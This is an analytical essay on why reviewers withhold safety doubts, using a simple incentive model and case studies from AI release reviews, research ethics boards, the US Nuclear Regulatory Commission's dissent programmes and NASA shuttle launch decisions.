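# Safety review that does not punish dissent, admitted uncertainty or honest error

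## Why reviewers keep doubts to themselves

In a safety review, an organisation asks experts whether something risky is safe enough to go ahead. Nuclear regulators review reactors, drug agencies review medicines, space agencies review launches, and the companies that build the most capable AI models review them before release. Some reviewers only advise, while others must approve the project before it can proceed.

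A review depends on reviewers stating their doubts, but they often have good reasons not to. A reviewer whose objection holds up a launch and later looks unfounded can lose standing, a promotion or a job. Staying silent usually carries little risk for the reviewer, even when the doubt was sound, because most risky projects do not fail, and when one does, it can be hard to establish who had suspected trouble.

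### How a review works

Before an AI model is released, for example, staff gather evidence about its risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public account of how it manages severe risks, describes tests that estimate whether a new model has reached a dangerous level of ability, for instance at cyberattacks or at helping someone make a biological weapon. Staff can add red-teaming, in which experts try to get harmful behaviour out of the model, and evaluations by outside parties. This may take more than one round. In *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, OpenAI explained that it first thought its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, then ran more evaluations and concluded that it had. Test scores alone do not settle such questions. OpenAI says the finding also reflected "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence",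 and one person's unease can count in a judgment of that kind.

The reviewers then advise the decision-maker. At OpenAI, the reviewers are the Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders. Their advice can range from approving deployment to asking for further evaluation or stronger protections, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, its leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. The company also documents why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for requiring structured safety documents earlier, before staff continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward).

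A dissent is a reviewer's stated disagreement, such as saying that a model is not ready for release. If the leadership releases the model anyway, it has overruled the reviewer. A decision-maker can also overrule a reviewer by stopping something the reviewer had cleared. A false alarm is a warning about a model that would have turned out safe. A miss is approving, or staying silent about, a model that turns out to be unsafe. The decision record is a dated entry that lists the decision, who made it, the evidence it was based on, and any doubts and objections.

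Some doubts surface anonymously in the press. In November 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed anyone could safely release their most powerful internal models. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources and quoted insiders without naming them. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the company might hold back "even when it costs us". The sources described lively debate inside both companies, so the doubts were hardly secret there. But people did not put their names to them in public, perhaps out of fear or perhaps only because they had promised confidentiality.

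### The reviewer's choice

A small model shows why an honest person might stay quiet. The reviewer thinks the product is unsafe with probability *p*. A false alarm costs the reviewer *F*, in reputation or career. Silence before an accident costs *M*, but only if someone traces the accident back to that silence, which happens with probability *q*. So warning has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and silence has an expected cost of *pqM*. Warning is the cheaper choice when

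*p* > *F* / (*F* + *qM*).

Doctors know the same formula as a rule for deciding when to treat a patient. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the classic version by Pauker and Kassirer, in which a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + *B*/*H*). Here *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who is ill and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who is not. Replacing *H* with *F* and *B* with *qM* gives the reviewer's formula. Its terms measure consequences for the reviewer, who makes the decision, whereas those in the doctor's formula measure consequences for the patient.

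If *F* is 1, *M* is 3 and *q* is 0.1, blame for a miss is three times as bad as blame for a false alarm but lands only one time in ten, so the reviewer's threshold for speaking up is 1/1.3, or 77%. If a needless delay means a loss of 1 for the organisation and an accident means a loss of 99, its own threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. The reviewer therefore has reason to keep back any doubt between 1% and 77%, even though the organisation needs to hear it. A reviewer who puts the danger at 30% faces expected blame of 0.7 for speaking up and 0.09 for staying silent, while the organisation faces an expected loss of nearly 30 if it goes ahead.

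OpenAI writes that it has treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. This policy works only if people who cannot rule out the danger are willing to say so.

This argument depends largely on *q* being small, and there is some evidence for that from outside safety. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, studied the American state commissions that regulate electricity prices. A utility has reason to publicise a regulator's mistake when the decision was too tough, but not when it was too generous. Less able regulators who care about their reputation can therefore avoid exposure by being generous. Leaver predicted that commissioners with longer terms, who have less reason to worry about how they look to future employers, would open more price reviews when a utility's costs were falling. The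 data fitted this prediction. Moving from five-year to six-year terms was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points in the chance of a review where operating expenses were lowest, and no change where they were highest. Households paid roughly $20 a year less. The study concerns prices rather than accidents, but the asymmetry is the same, and *Why do experts give simple advice? (2022)* also notes, from theory, that weaker career incentives, such as those under tenure, can improve behaviour.

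*The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) argues more generally that where oversight relies on complaints, officials have an incentive to give people what they want, because someone who gains from an official's error will rarely report it. Chicago Booth's *Inefficiency Is a Matter of Perspective* describes Prendergast's follow-up study of the Los Angeles police. Like a warning, an arrest acts on a suspicion that may prove wrong, and the suspect will complain if it does. From 1998 the department investigated every complaint, up from between 50% and 70%. It fired 55 officers that year, compared with an average of 13 a year from 1992 to 1997. Narcotics arrests fell by half between 1998 and 2001. Shootings involving officers also fell, by 45% in 1998, so some of the new caution was probably welcome. Still, officers seem to have learned that they could not get into trouble for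 failing to make an arrest.

### What moves the threshold

Only the ratio of *qM* to *F* matters in the formula, so an organisation can work on either side of it. A decision record works mainly on *q*. If the record lists who reviewed the product, what evidence they saw and what they answered, an investigator can later find the reviewer who saw a bad result and raised nothing. Softer treatment of false alarms works on *F*. With *M* held at 3, the numbers come out like this:

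| Arrangement | *F* | *q* | Reviewer warns above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 0.1 | 77% |
| Lower cost of false alarms only | 0.2 | 0.1 | 40% |
| Decision record only | 1 | 0.9 | 27% |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.9 | 7% |

Even with both changes, reviewers would keep doubts between 1% and 7% to themselves. The third row probably overstates the benefit of record-keeping, because a record shows who raised a false alarm as well as who stayed silent. If records doubled the penalty for a false alarm to 2, the threshold would be 43% instead of 27%, which is a reason to introduce the two changes together.

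These figures are illustrative, and the direction of the effects is more trustworthy than the percentages because real reviews break some of the model's assumptions. The model assumes that only reputation matters, but most reviewers would be horrified by an accident even if nobody blamed them. If that distress counts for as much as the blame, it adds another 3 units whether or not the accident is traced to them, and the starting threshold falls from 77% to 23%. The model also gives the reviewer only two options, whereas a reviewer with a 10% doubt can often ask for one more test, which is less embarrassing than a flat objection. People also don't reliably follow such formulas. Djulbegovic and colleagues note that thresholds from the classic medical model have often looked implausibly far from the ones doctors act on.

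A bigger assumption is that the decision-maker believes the warning. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure (2026)*, a model of staff who report wrongdoing in Britain's National Health Service, drops that assumption. In the model, reporting lowers the whistleblower's payoff by *c*. The payoff then rises by *B* if the organisation validates the report, or falls by a punishment *P* if it declines the report. Silence leaves the payoff unchanged. Reporting is therefore worthwhile only when the chance of validation exceeds (*P* + *c*)/(*P* + *B*). Whether the concern is true matters only insofar as it makes validation more likely. With *P* at 3, *B* at 1 and *c* at 0.5, a member of staff who is certain of the facts is still better off keeping quiet unless the chance of validation is above 87.5%.

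Even when the decision-maker listens, a warning that stops a release also prevents the accident that would have proved the warning right. If colleagues treat every such warning as a false alarm, the reviewer loses *F* each time. With the starting numbers, *F* is 1 and the expected loss from silence is never more than 0.3, so the reviewer does better to stay silent even when certain. If colleagues instead give every untested warning the benefit of the doubt, calling for a halt becomes the safe choice for the reviewer. *Endogenous Vindication (2025)* cites a model by Camara and Dupuis in which an expert escapes judgment by recommending inaction.

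### When reviewers object to everything

Heavy blame for misses can push a reviewer's threshold for objecting too low. Suppose an organisation keeps *F* at 1 and *q* at 0.9 but raises *M* to 300 by dismissing or prosecuting anyone who approved a product that failed. The reviewer now objects at any doubt above 0.4%, well below the 1% at which delay is justified. Much milder blame has the same effect where delay is more harmful relative to an accident. If an accident is only nine times as bad as a needless delay, the organisation's threshold is 10%, and the reviewer in the last row of the table already objects too often.

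American research ethics came close to this. Hospitals and universities there have institutional review boards, committees that must approve studies on people. In June 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy volunteer, died after taking part in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins. Within weeks federal investigators arrived, and OHRP (2001), the Office for Human Research Protections, recorded in a letter to the university that they had met the chairs of its three boards and 21 board members. For those reviewers *q* was close to 1. The office shut down studies at Johns Hopkins, and an earlier wave of shutdowns had already hit other institutions between 1998 and 2000. (*Astralcodexten IRB history error* sorts out these dates, which some accounts run together.)

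According to the blog Astral Codex Ten's review of a book by Simon Whitney, a former member of Stanford's board, institutions reacted by hiring administrators to keep regulators from finding fault. The staff of Northwestern University's board grew from two people in the late 1990s to 45 in 2007. Another board insisted that volunteers who were rubbed with cotton swabs in a study of skin bacteria be warned that they might catch smallpox, which has been extinct in the wild since the 1970s.

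How much harm this caution does is disputed. The blog's estimate of tens of thousands of American deaths a year from delayed research was offered with low confidence and deserves little weight. *Responses to Commentaries on "Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It"* answers a critic who saw no evidence that the boards delay trials. It cites a large study in which approval took a median of 216 days from the first planning call. That figure shows that approval was slow, but not how much time a sensible board would have saved.

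Blame can also make people avoid the decision altogether. *Maternal and perinatal death surveillance and response*, a systematic review of research on how hospitals examine the deaths of mothers and babies, found a few studies in which the examinations did harm. Some staff became afraid to work on the labour ward, and some referred unstable patients elsewhere when they should not have. In the most extreme example, referral hospitals turned away women who seemed likely to die, possibly to protect their mortality figures.

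An institution has to attach consequences to silence without making people terrified to approve anything. Two of the four measures that can help are recording decisions with their reasons and making overrulings visible. A decision-maker who overrules a reviewer writes down the reasons and signs them, and people beyond the two of them can read the result. This helps most where decision-makers tend to dismiss warnings, because it links a later accident to the person who chose to take the risk.

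An institution can also limit how many approvals rest on one person, since a hurried reviewer may never form a doubt. The chance of a miss also grows with the number of approvals. Someone who clears 200 products a year, each with an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, has an 87% chance of clearing at least one unsafe product, even if every judgment was reasonable. With 20 products the chance is 18%. Because no caseload removes the risk entirely, the remaining measure is to tolerate reviewer error, including both false alarms and honest misses. Institutions have tried all four measures in very different settings, and the questions in each case are whether people spoke up, whether they were heard, and what happened to them.

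## Formal objections at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the country's civilian reactors, has had written rules for dissent since 1980. Staff can use the non-concurrence process to object to a draft document, or file a differing professional opinion to object to a position the agency has already taken. In both processes, the objection goes into a decision record and a senior manager must consider it. Yet in repeated surveys, some NRC staff have said that using these processes would damage a career.

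### Objecting to a draft

Several staff members usually have to sign, or "concur" in, an NRC document before the agency issues it. In one example from *Chillin' at the NRC* (Lochbaum, 2015), ten inspectors and supervisors reviewed an inspection report on the Oconee plant in South Carolina. (Lochbaum worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has often criticised the agency.) Someone who won't sign can ask to come off the list of signatories, or can file a non-concurrence under the rules in NRC (2020), a management directive.

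Only employees who wrote the document, contributed to it, were assigned to review it or must sign it have a right to file. Contractors cannot file. The filer must normally have tried to settle the matter by talking first. They then complete the first part of a form, giving the reasons for the objection, its possible effect on the agency's mission and any alternative. A programme manager in the Office of Enforcement checks that the filer is eligible, and may bring the filer and the decision-maker together to look for a quick solution.

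If that fails, the filer's supervisor reads and signs the form, and can add comments or join the objection. An "approver", normally the senior manager one level above the person who will issue the document, appoints a coordinator or takes on that job too. The coordinator agrees a summary of the issues with the filer and writes the agency's evaluation, in enough detail for an independent reader to follow the reasoning. Everyone who has to sign the document then sees the form, and people who have already signed can withdraw their signatures. The approver answers the objection. Once the approver has signed the form, the agency can issue the document, with or without changes. It can do so earlier only in rare cases, after consulting the director of the Office of Enforcement.

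This comes close to a visible overruling, although the filer has some say in how visible it is. The agency has to write an evaluation only if the filer asks for one. It keeps all the forms, and other staff can normally read them, but it publishes a form only if the filer asks and management agrees. Outsiders can also try to get a form through a freedom-of-information request. If the filer eventually agrees to sign the disputed document, the document does not mention the objection.

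Some objections are about small changes. In a 2013 case whose record the NRC has published, the filers wanted to add three paragraphs of clarification to an assessment of licensing issues for a planned new type of reactor. A filer cannot appeal the approver's answer, but one who still disagrees after the document comes out can start a new objection by filing a professional opinion.

### Objecting to a settled position

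Employees and contractors can file a differing professional opinion, even if they had no involvement with the document that set out the position they dispute. The main exceptions are the commissioners and some staff in policy-making posts, under the programme's directive (NRC, 2023). The filer describes the agency's position, what is wrong with it and what might happen if the agency keeps it. They also rate the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity as high, medium or low. The programme does not accept anonymous filings, but someone who wants confidentiality can ask a manager to submit the opinion for them.

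If the programme manager accepts the filing and informal talks don't resolve it, a panel, normally of three people, examines it. The filer can suggest names, and one member should come from that list. The chair is a senior manager or adviser, normally from another office. No member should have authority over the filer and, as far as possible, none should have helped form the disputed position. The panel agrees a summary of the issues with the filer, interviews whoever it needs to and writes a report. The panel is not supposed to consider the filer's motives or qualifications.

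The panel only advises. The decision-maker is usually the head or deputy head of the office or region where the disputed position originated, so an office head can rule on an objection to that office's own work. The decision-maker must send the filer a memo with the decision and the reasons, and anyone who later reads the file can see whether the decision followed the panel's advice. The 2023 goals totaled 135 business days: 10 for screening, 10 for informal resolution, 10 for setting up the panel, 75 for its report and 30 for the decision.

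An employee, but not a contractor, then has 15 business days to appeal. The appeal goes to the executive director for operations, the agency's most senior staff official, or to the commissioners if the office reports to them. The original decision-maker responds in writing, and whoever hears the appeal can review the case as they see fit, without a new panel. The goal was to decide an appeal within 77 business days, and the decision is final.

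The agency puts the objection, the panel's report, the decision and any appeal into one file and keeps it for 30 years. Staff can find closed cases on an internal website. As with non-concurrences, the agency makes a case public only if the filer requests it and management agrees. Even so, NRC (2014) described the agency as the only one with a similar process that publishes summaries of its decisions.

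### One objection, from filing to departure

The rules about who may sit on a panel respond to a problem in an older version of the programme. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC’s Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2000) describes the case of an unnamed former employee who believed that the NRC had based a position on incorrect information and filed a professional opinion. The panel member assigned to check the calculations behind the position had worked on the original calculations.

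The panel sent its findings to the executive director in 1991. The filer received the decision in 1994, and the process took five years in all. By 2000 the agency still had not decided how to implement the outcome. The filer told the auditors that, while the case was open, his supervisor had said his next performance evaluation should not surprise him, which he took as a threat. He sensed hostility at work, even from a few of the commissioners, and eventually left. He said he would still be at the NRC if he had not filed. This is one person's account, and the auditors referred the matter to NRC management without deciding whether anyone had retaliated.

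Under the 2023 rules he should have had a decision within 30 business days of the panel's report, and filing must not count against anyone in a performance appraisal. But the rules also let a supervisor continue an "unrelated personnel action" against someone who has filed. Supervisors probably need that freedom, because otherwise an employee facing dismissal could file an objection for protection. But it also makes retaliation hard to prove, because a poor review after a filing might be revenge, an honest judgment of poor work or both.

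Another case from the same audit suggests that the choice of reviewers can affect the outcome. At the time, staff had to file a less formal "differing professional view" before they could file a professional opinion. One filer's view went to a panel whose members all reported to a director who disagreed with the filer, and the panel rejected it. The filer then filed a professional opinion, and a second panel, whose members did not report to that director, reversed the result.

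### What happened to people who filed

The auditors interviewed 59 people, including 27 who had filed an objection. Sixteen of the 27 said that some form of retaliation follows a filing. Across all the interviews, 18 people described 30 instances of what they saw as retaliation or a chilling effect, in which people keep concerns to themselves because of what they believe happened to others who spoke up. About half were harms to a person, such as a worse appraisal, a move away from an area of expertise, or an investigation of the person who raised the issue. The others were complaints about the process, such as a panel that had not addressed the whole objection. The auditors recorded all 30 as perceptions and did not establish how many were reprisals.

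Only nine of the filers thought the agency had directly addressed their issue, but 18 said they would use the programme again and three said they never would. The executive director replied that the programme existed for disclosure, not consensus, so the agency should not judge it by whether filers liked the outcome. That is a fair response to filers who were unhappy about losing an argument, but it doesn't address the appraisals.

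Later surveys covered either the whole workforce or only people who had filed objections. The agency commissioned or ran them, but outsiders made many of the figures widely known. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* reported on a survey of non-concurrence filers that the NRC released in 2014, hours after a senator cited it at a hearing. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, published results from a study that the agency had released only with parts blacked out.

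| Survey | Respondents | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole workforce, 2005, 2009 and 2012 | 2,269, then 3,404, then 2,981 | In the latest, 61% said staff could take the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal | Lochbaum |
| Non-concurrence filers, 2013 | Not given | 75% reported poor performance reviews after filing, 63% exclusion from work activities and 25% a missed promotion | Government Executive |
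| Whole workforce, 2015 | Not given, but such surveys typically reached nearly 80% of staff | 68% said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation | Lochbaum |
| Professional-opinion filers, 2016 | Possibly one | 100% reported a negative consequence | Lochbaum |

The 75% figure is the best known, but it may be based on very few people. Six, five and two people out of eight would give 75%, 63% and 25%. However, 32% of respondents to the same survey thought the agency had fully considered their views, which is impossible with eight respondents. Different questions may have had different numbers of respondents, in which case the 75% could even be a share of only those who had already reported some harm. The 100% figure is weaker still. Lochbaum acknowledged that it might come from a single person, but added that more than one filer had privately described answering that way. Lochbaum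 worked out from the percentages in an earlier survey of professional-opinion filers, in 2013, that about nine people had answered.

Surveys of filers can also miss the people who fared worst. For its 2014 assessment, the NRC surveyed the 12 professional-opinion filers who were still at the agency and was pleased with their feedback. The man who left after his five-year case would not have received that questionnaire.

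There is less evidence of proven retaliation, but there is some. According to Government Executive, the NRC's enforcement office wrote that the inspector general had substantiated several of the complaints about poor performance reviews. Renee Pedersen, who had managed both programmes for many years, wrote the study that Lochbaum obtained, which the agency circulated internally in January 2018. Pedersen consulted the inspector general, the personnel and legal offices and the staff union, and found that there appeared to have been five reports of reprisal in three years. If all five came from people who had filed formally, and there were about ten filings a year, then one filer in six reported reprisal. But some reports may have come from people who raised concerns informally, and a report is not proof. People who fear reprisal may also be reluctant to report it.

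An NRC spokesman cited the chief of the agency's risk analysis division as a counterexample, because he had filed a non-concurrence and kept his job. Someone that senior is probably safer than a new inspector. Filers told the auditors in 2000 that colleagues close to retirement were more willing to risk filing. One long-serving filer, who was not afraid for himself, had advised a newer employee not to file.

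For people deciding whether to speak, the consequences they expect matter more than those they would actually face. In the 2015 survey, 20% of staff had heard of someone who met a negative reaction within the past year after raising a differing view. Reprisals were not necessarily common, since news of a few cases can reach hundreds of people. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC and Safety Culture* quotes a focus group participant as saying that "the unwritten policy … is you will not — not concur."

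Lochbaum's most pointed comparison is with Davis-Besse, an Ohio reactor that the NRC kept shut until 2004 because its owner had not done enough to repair the plant's safety culture. There, 70% of workers felt free to raise concerns with management, while 69% at the NRC were willing to use the formal routes. These figures are less comparable than they look, because someone may talk freely to a manager and still be reluctant to file a form. Beyond the advocacy group's reading, the NRC Office of the Inspector General also concluded that employees were concerned about using both routes because of potential negative consequences.

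### The 2026 revision

The NRC had already tried to improve the programme. In 2018 one of its specialists collected more than 400 concerns about it from interviews, written comments and earlier assessments. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) reports that filers worried mainly about effectiveness, such as whether a review was independent and reached the right answer, while the managers who decided the cases worried mainly about efficiency. Harrison said the project's biggest challenge was to make the process more effective while using fewer staff hours.

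Harrison recommended a graded approach, with quick handling for minor or repeated objections and a full panel for serious ones. The agency would grade an objection after accepting it. Senior leaders strongly agreed that the project should not make either process harder to enter. Harrison also warned against measuring success by the number of filings, since it can rise or fall for good or bad reasons.

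In March 2026 the agency went much further in trying to speed up reviews. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reported that non-concurrences had historically taken 59 business days and that the NRC now aims to finish them in 11 to 15. The goal for professional opinions fell from 135 business days, which the agency had not always met, to between 11 and 21. A new screening tool ranks each objection by safety significance, and higher-ranked objections get more resources. Staff also check whether the agency has already dealt with the same issue. People assigned to a case now work on nothing else until they finish it, instead of fitting it around their normal jobs.

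Mike King, the executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that staff used the two routes about ten times a year or fewer. He said the agency had been "pretty slow" to resolve these cases and that many were not very significant for safety. Congress had also pushed for change through the ADVANCE Act, which directed the NRC to keep a dissent's effect on decisions and schedules in proportion to the dissent's safety significance.

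The complaint about delay is well founded. In the five years before the 2000 audit, professional opinions took about 200 days on average if two very slow cases are excluded, and over 900 if they are included. The goal also grew, from 120 days in NRC (2015) to 135 business days, or 27 weeks, in 2023. A warning about a reactor is much less useful if the answer takes years, and a non-concurrence that holds up a document for months gives colleagues a reason to resent whoever filed it. The rules already forbid managers to hold filers accountable for such delays, but shortening the delays would probably protect filers better. Full-time staff are the easiest part of the revision to defend, because they can speed up a review without making it less thorough.

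They are unlikely to account for all of the cut. Under the 2023 rules, the panel had 75 business days (15 weeks) for its report alone, while the entire process now has about four weeks at most. King said the changes would not make reviews less thorough. The only evidence so far is two pilots, which averaged 7.5 business days. Both were non-concurrences, so they give little indication of whether a panel can examine a hard professional opinion in the new time. They also measured speed, which was the decision-makers' main concern in 2018, but not whether the filers thought their objections were handled properly.

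The screening tool is harder to judge. Staff can still file, so the revision formally keeps to the 2018 agreement on access. But the two sides often disagree about how much an issue matters for safety. Suppose an inspector thinks a crack could spread during an accident and a manager thinks it is harmless. If the agency ranks the crack as minor at the start, it has largely accepted the manager's view before anyone has examined the inspector's, and a brief review will probably confirm the ranking. Managers could then decide in advance which dissent matters without refusing to hear any of it.

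With so few cases, mistakes in screening would be hard to notice. If one filing in ten is serious and the tool wrongly ranks a fifth of those as minor, it would misrank a serious filing about once every five years. The check for repeated issues saves effort when the first answer was sound, but it could also have stopped the filer in 2000 whose objection succeeded only before a second, more independent panel.

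The agency could reduce these risks without giving up much speed. Someone outside the office that took the disputed position could do the ranking, sign it and record the reasons in the decision record. On its 2023 form, the agency already asked people filing professional opinions to rate the safety significance of their own issue. If the filer's rating is "high" and the agency's tool produces "low", that disagreement is a good reason to review the objection fully.

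## Dissent at NASA, from the shuttle to Starliner

Engineers at NASA often disagree about a launch that is days away or a crew already in orbit, so they need answers faster than objectors at the NRC, who can usually wait a few weeks. The agency lost the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003 after managers had dismissed engineers' doubts. It has since promised dissenters a hearing up to the level of the administrator, who runs the agency, and has given some engineers and safety staff a chain of command separate from the programmes they check. Two senior officials formally opposed a shuttle launch in 2006, were overruled, and went on to do well in their careers. But in 2024, with the formal protections still in force, staff working on Boeing's Starliner capsule found it hard to argue for caution.

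### Challenger and Columbia

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. The forecast was for freezing weather, and they feared the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints. Their data were patchy. The seals had leaked worst on the coldest launch so far, at 53°F (12°C), but they had also leaked on a warm day. NASA managers on the call attacked the recommendation. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, during which one told the vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. When the call resumed, the company recommended launching. A seal failed, and all seven astronauts died.

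A presidential commission found that the officials who gave the final approval had never heard about the engineers' objection. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that a contractor normally had to show that the shuttle was ready to fly, but on the call that night the engineers had to prove that it was not.

In January 2003, a piece of foam insulation fell from Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. Engineers asked three times for military images of the wing in orbit. Managers refused, partly because nobody had shown that the images were essential, but the engineers needed them to find out how bad the damage was. One of the engineers, Rodney Rocha, wrote a strongly worded email about the refusal but did not send it because he didn't want to bypass his superiors. During reentry, hot gas entered the wing and destroyed the shuttle, killing another seven astronauts.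 The accident board concluded that engineers had again had to prove that a situation was unsafe.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is weak. Suppose an engineer thinks a seal has a 30% chance of failing, and nobody can prove the launch safe or unsafe. The launch waits if the programme has to prove safety, but if the engineer has to prove danger, it goes ahead at a risk that few people would knowingly accept. An engineer who objects without proof may also look unprepared, which makes it more tempting to say nothing. Roberto (2026), in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, recalls studying Columbia with two colleagues and concluding that leaders can actively play down a threat when the evidence for it is ambiguous.

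### Formal dissent and technical authority

NASA's protection of dissent and its separate technical chain both stem from the Columbia board's report, according to NASA (2013). The agency wrote them into a new edition of its rules for spaceflight projects (NASA, 2007). Under the agency's rules, someone who takes part in a decision can agree with it, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and file a dissent.

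A disagreement becomes a formal dissent when someone judges that a decision or action is not in NASA's best interests and is important enough for higher management to review promptly. NASA's training slides, *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023), distinguish this from informal dissent, which is ordinary, well-reasoned disagreement and is described as healthy. People can turn an informal dissent into a formal one after consulting others and documenting the issue, and the slides rule out retribution. Until 2020, NASA called a formal dissent a "Dissenting Opinion".

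The two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. A higher manager decides, and the decision goes into the project's records. A dissenter who is still not satisfied can appeal up the hierarchy, as far as the administrator if necessary. The process has no standing equivalent of the NRC's three-person panel. A NASA memo requires staff to report each formal dissent at least two levels of management above the original decision. This is useful because a manager one level up may be working to the same deadline as the person who made the decision. Each NASA centre must also keep a list of its dissents, showing the current status of each and the level it has reached.

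Technical authority gives some reviewers a boss outside the project they review. The National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018) explains that NASA separates programmatic authority, which runs the missions, from institutional authority, which covers the rest of the organisation. The technical authorities belong to the institutional side and cover engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medicine. An engineer who holds this authority on a project answers ultimately to NASA's chief engineer, not to the project manager. NASA's *Technical Authority Process*, another set of slides, justifies the arrangement by citing the two shuttle accidents as cases where pressure to keep flying had weakened attention to safety.

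A separate chain of command protects a reviewer from the manager whose launch the reviewer's objection would delay. But the administrator heads both chains and can still overrule the reviewer.

### The no-go votes on STS-121

NASA was still revising its project rules in June 2006, when it had to decide whether to launch the shuttle Discovery on mission STS-121. On the only flight since Columbia, a one-pound piece of foam had come off the fuel tank. NASA removed the part that had shed it, which left the ice-frost ramps as the biggest worry. These were pieces of foam that covered 37 metal fittings on the tank to stop ice from forming.

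The largest piece known to have come off a ramp weighed 0.09 pounds, compared with 1.67 pounds for the piece that doomed Columbia. But according to computer models, pieces of up to 0.2 pounds could break away and cause catastrophic damage if one hit the wrong place at the wrong moment. Engineers had tested a new design in a wind tunnel, and a large chunk of it blew off. The old design did better in the same test, so managers kept it. Bryan O'Connor, NASA's head of safety, and Chris Scolese, its chief engineer, had already opposed that decision, according to Spaceflight Now.

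O'Connor and Scolese objected again at the flight readiness review, a two-day meeting in a packed room of about 250 people. When Bill Gerstenmaier, who ran NASA's space operations, polled the board, everyone else was "go". The launch certificate included the statement "I concur with proceeding with this mission" for each board member to sign. Harwood (2006) reported in *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew* that O'Connor and Scolese both crossed this out. Scolese wrote, "I remain no go based upon potential loss of vehicle", and added that he would not appeal, because the crew of a damaged shuttle could shelter in the International Space Station. O'Connor wrote that he was no-go because of the ramps, but that he would not appeal and concurred with proceeding. NASA posted the certificate on its website three days after the review.

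The administrator, Mike Griffin, had overruled them, and he explained why at a press conference straight after the review, recorded in SpaceRef's *NASA STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing (Transcript)* (2006). He argued that the shuttle had flown 114 times without losing a vehicle to these ramps. If foam did damage Discovery, the crew would still reach orbit, where they could inspect the shuttle, try to repair it or wait in the station for rescue. Waiting for a new design would also mean fitting more flights into the last years before the shuttle's retirement in 2010, and he wanted to avoid that schedule pressure. He accepted that another major accident would end the shuttle programme.

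The clean flight record he cited was little evidence against the engineers' rating of the ramps as "probable/catastrophic". The shuttle had never before flown with a system in that category. According to Harwood (2006), in *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes*, the rating meant that a catastrophe was probable over about 100 flights. If "probable" means a 50% chance, the risk is about 0.7% per flight, and there is a 45% chance of no disaster in 114 flights. Shuttles had also flown 112 times without losing a vehicle to foam before a foam strike led to the loss of Columbia.

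Griffin, however, spoke of the event as probable over the next 16 flights. That would mean a risk of about 4% per flight, and the chance of 114 flights without a disaster would be below 1%. He was right to doubt that the risk was that high, but the engineers' rating did not imply it was. Even a risk of 0.7% per flight gives an 11% chance of losing a shuttle over 17 more flights, but only about 2% over three, which fits Griffin's plan to fly a few times while engineers worked on a better ramp. Wayne Hale, the shuttle programme's manager, said that people had been arguing about process and definitions for about six weeks.

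The plan to shelter in the station also relied on a rescue shuttle that would have the same ramps. NASA could launch it about six weeks after a call for help, and the station could support everyone for around 82 days. But O'Connor admitted that there would be no time to change the ramps and that NASA would have to think hard before launching.

### Why both sides could live with the decision

By the end of the review, the disagreement was about the risk of losing the vehicle. O'Connor thought that risk was just inside the unacceptable range, but he thought the risk to the crew was acceptable and said everyone in the room agreed. He could therefore vote against the launch without believing that Griffin was gambling with seven lives. If he and Scolese had thought the risk to the crew was unacceptable, they would probably have done more than write a note on the certificate.

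O'Connor told reporters that he had voted no-go partly to make sure the decision went up to Griffin, the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch* reported. He believed the risk was too high for the shuttle programme to accept by itself, but that Griffin, as administrator, had the authority to accept it. A dissent would normally have led to a second review at a higher level, but Griffin was already in the room, so he heard the argument directly and accepted the risk there. Before the Challenger launch, by contrast, top officials had not known there was an objection.

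Griffin also said that the chief engineer and the safety chief were obliged to say exactly what they thought, but that "advisors advise" and the administrator decides. He said they were paid to worry about this flight, while he was paid to worry about later ones too. All three could therefore do their jobs properly and still disagree. He also asked people to point out flaws in his reasoning. In a joint statement, O'Connor and Scolese said that the agency was accepting the risk "with its eyes wide open" (Harwood, 2006, *Safety chief, top engineer discuss shuttle decision*).

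"No-go, but no objection" is an odd position, and a reporter at the press conference asked how he could explain it to a neighbour. O'Connor's account of the rules explains the wording of the two men's notes well enough. Perhaps they softened their dissent to avoid embarrassing the agency, but that seems less likely because both had opposed the old ramps before the press was watching.

Discovery launched on 4 July 2006 and landed safely on 17 July. The dissenters' careers did not suffer. O'Connor remained NASA's safety chief until he retired in 2011. Scolese became associate administrator, one of the agency's top posts, in 2007, while Griffin was still in charge, and was acting administrator for part of 2009. He later ran NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center and then the National Reconnaissance Office, which operates American spy satellites.

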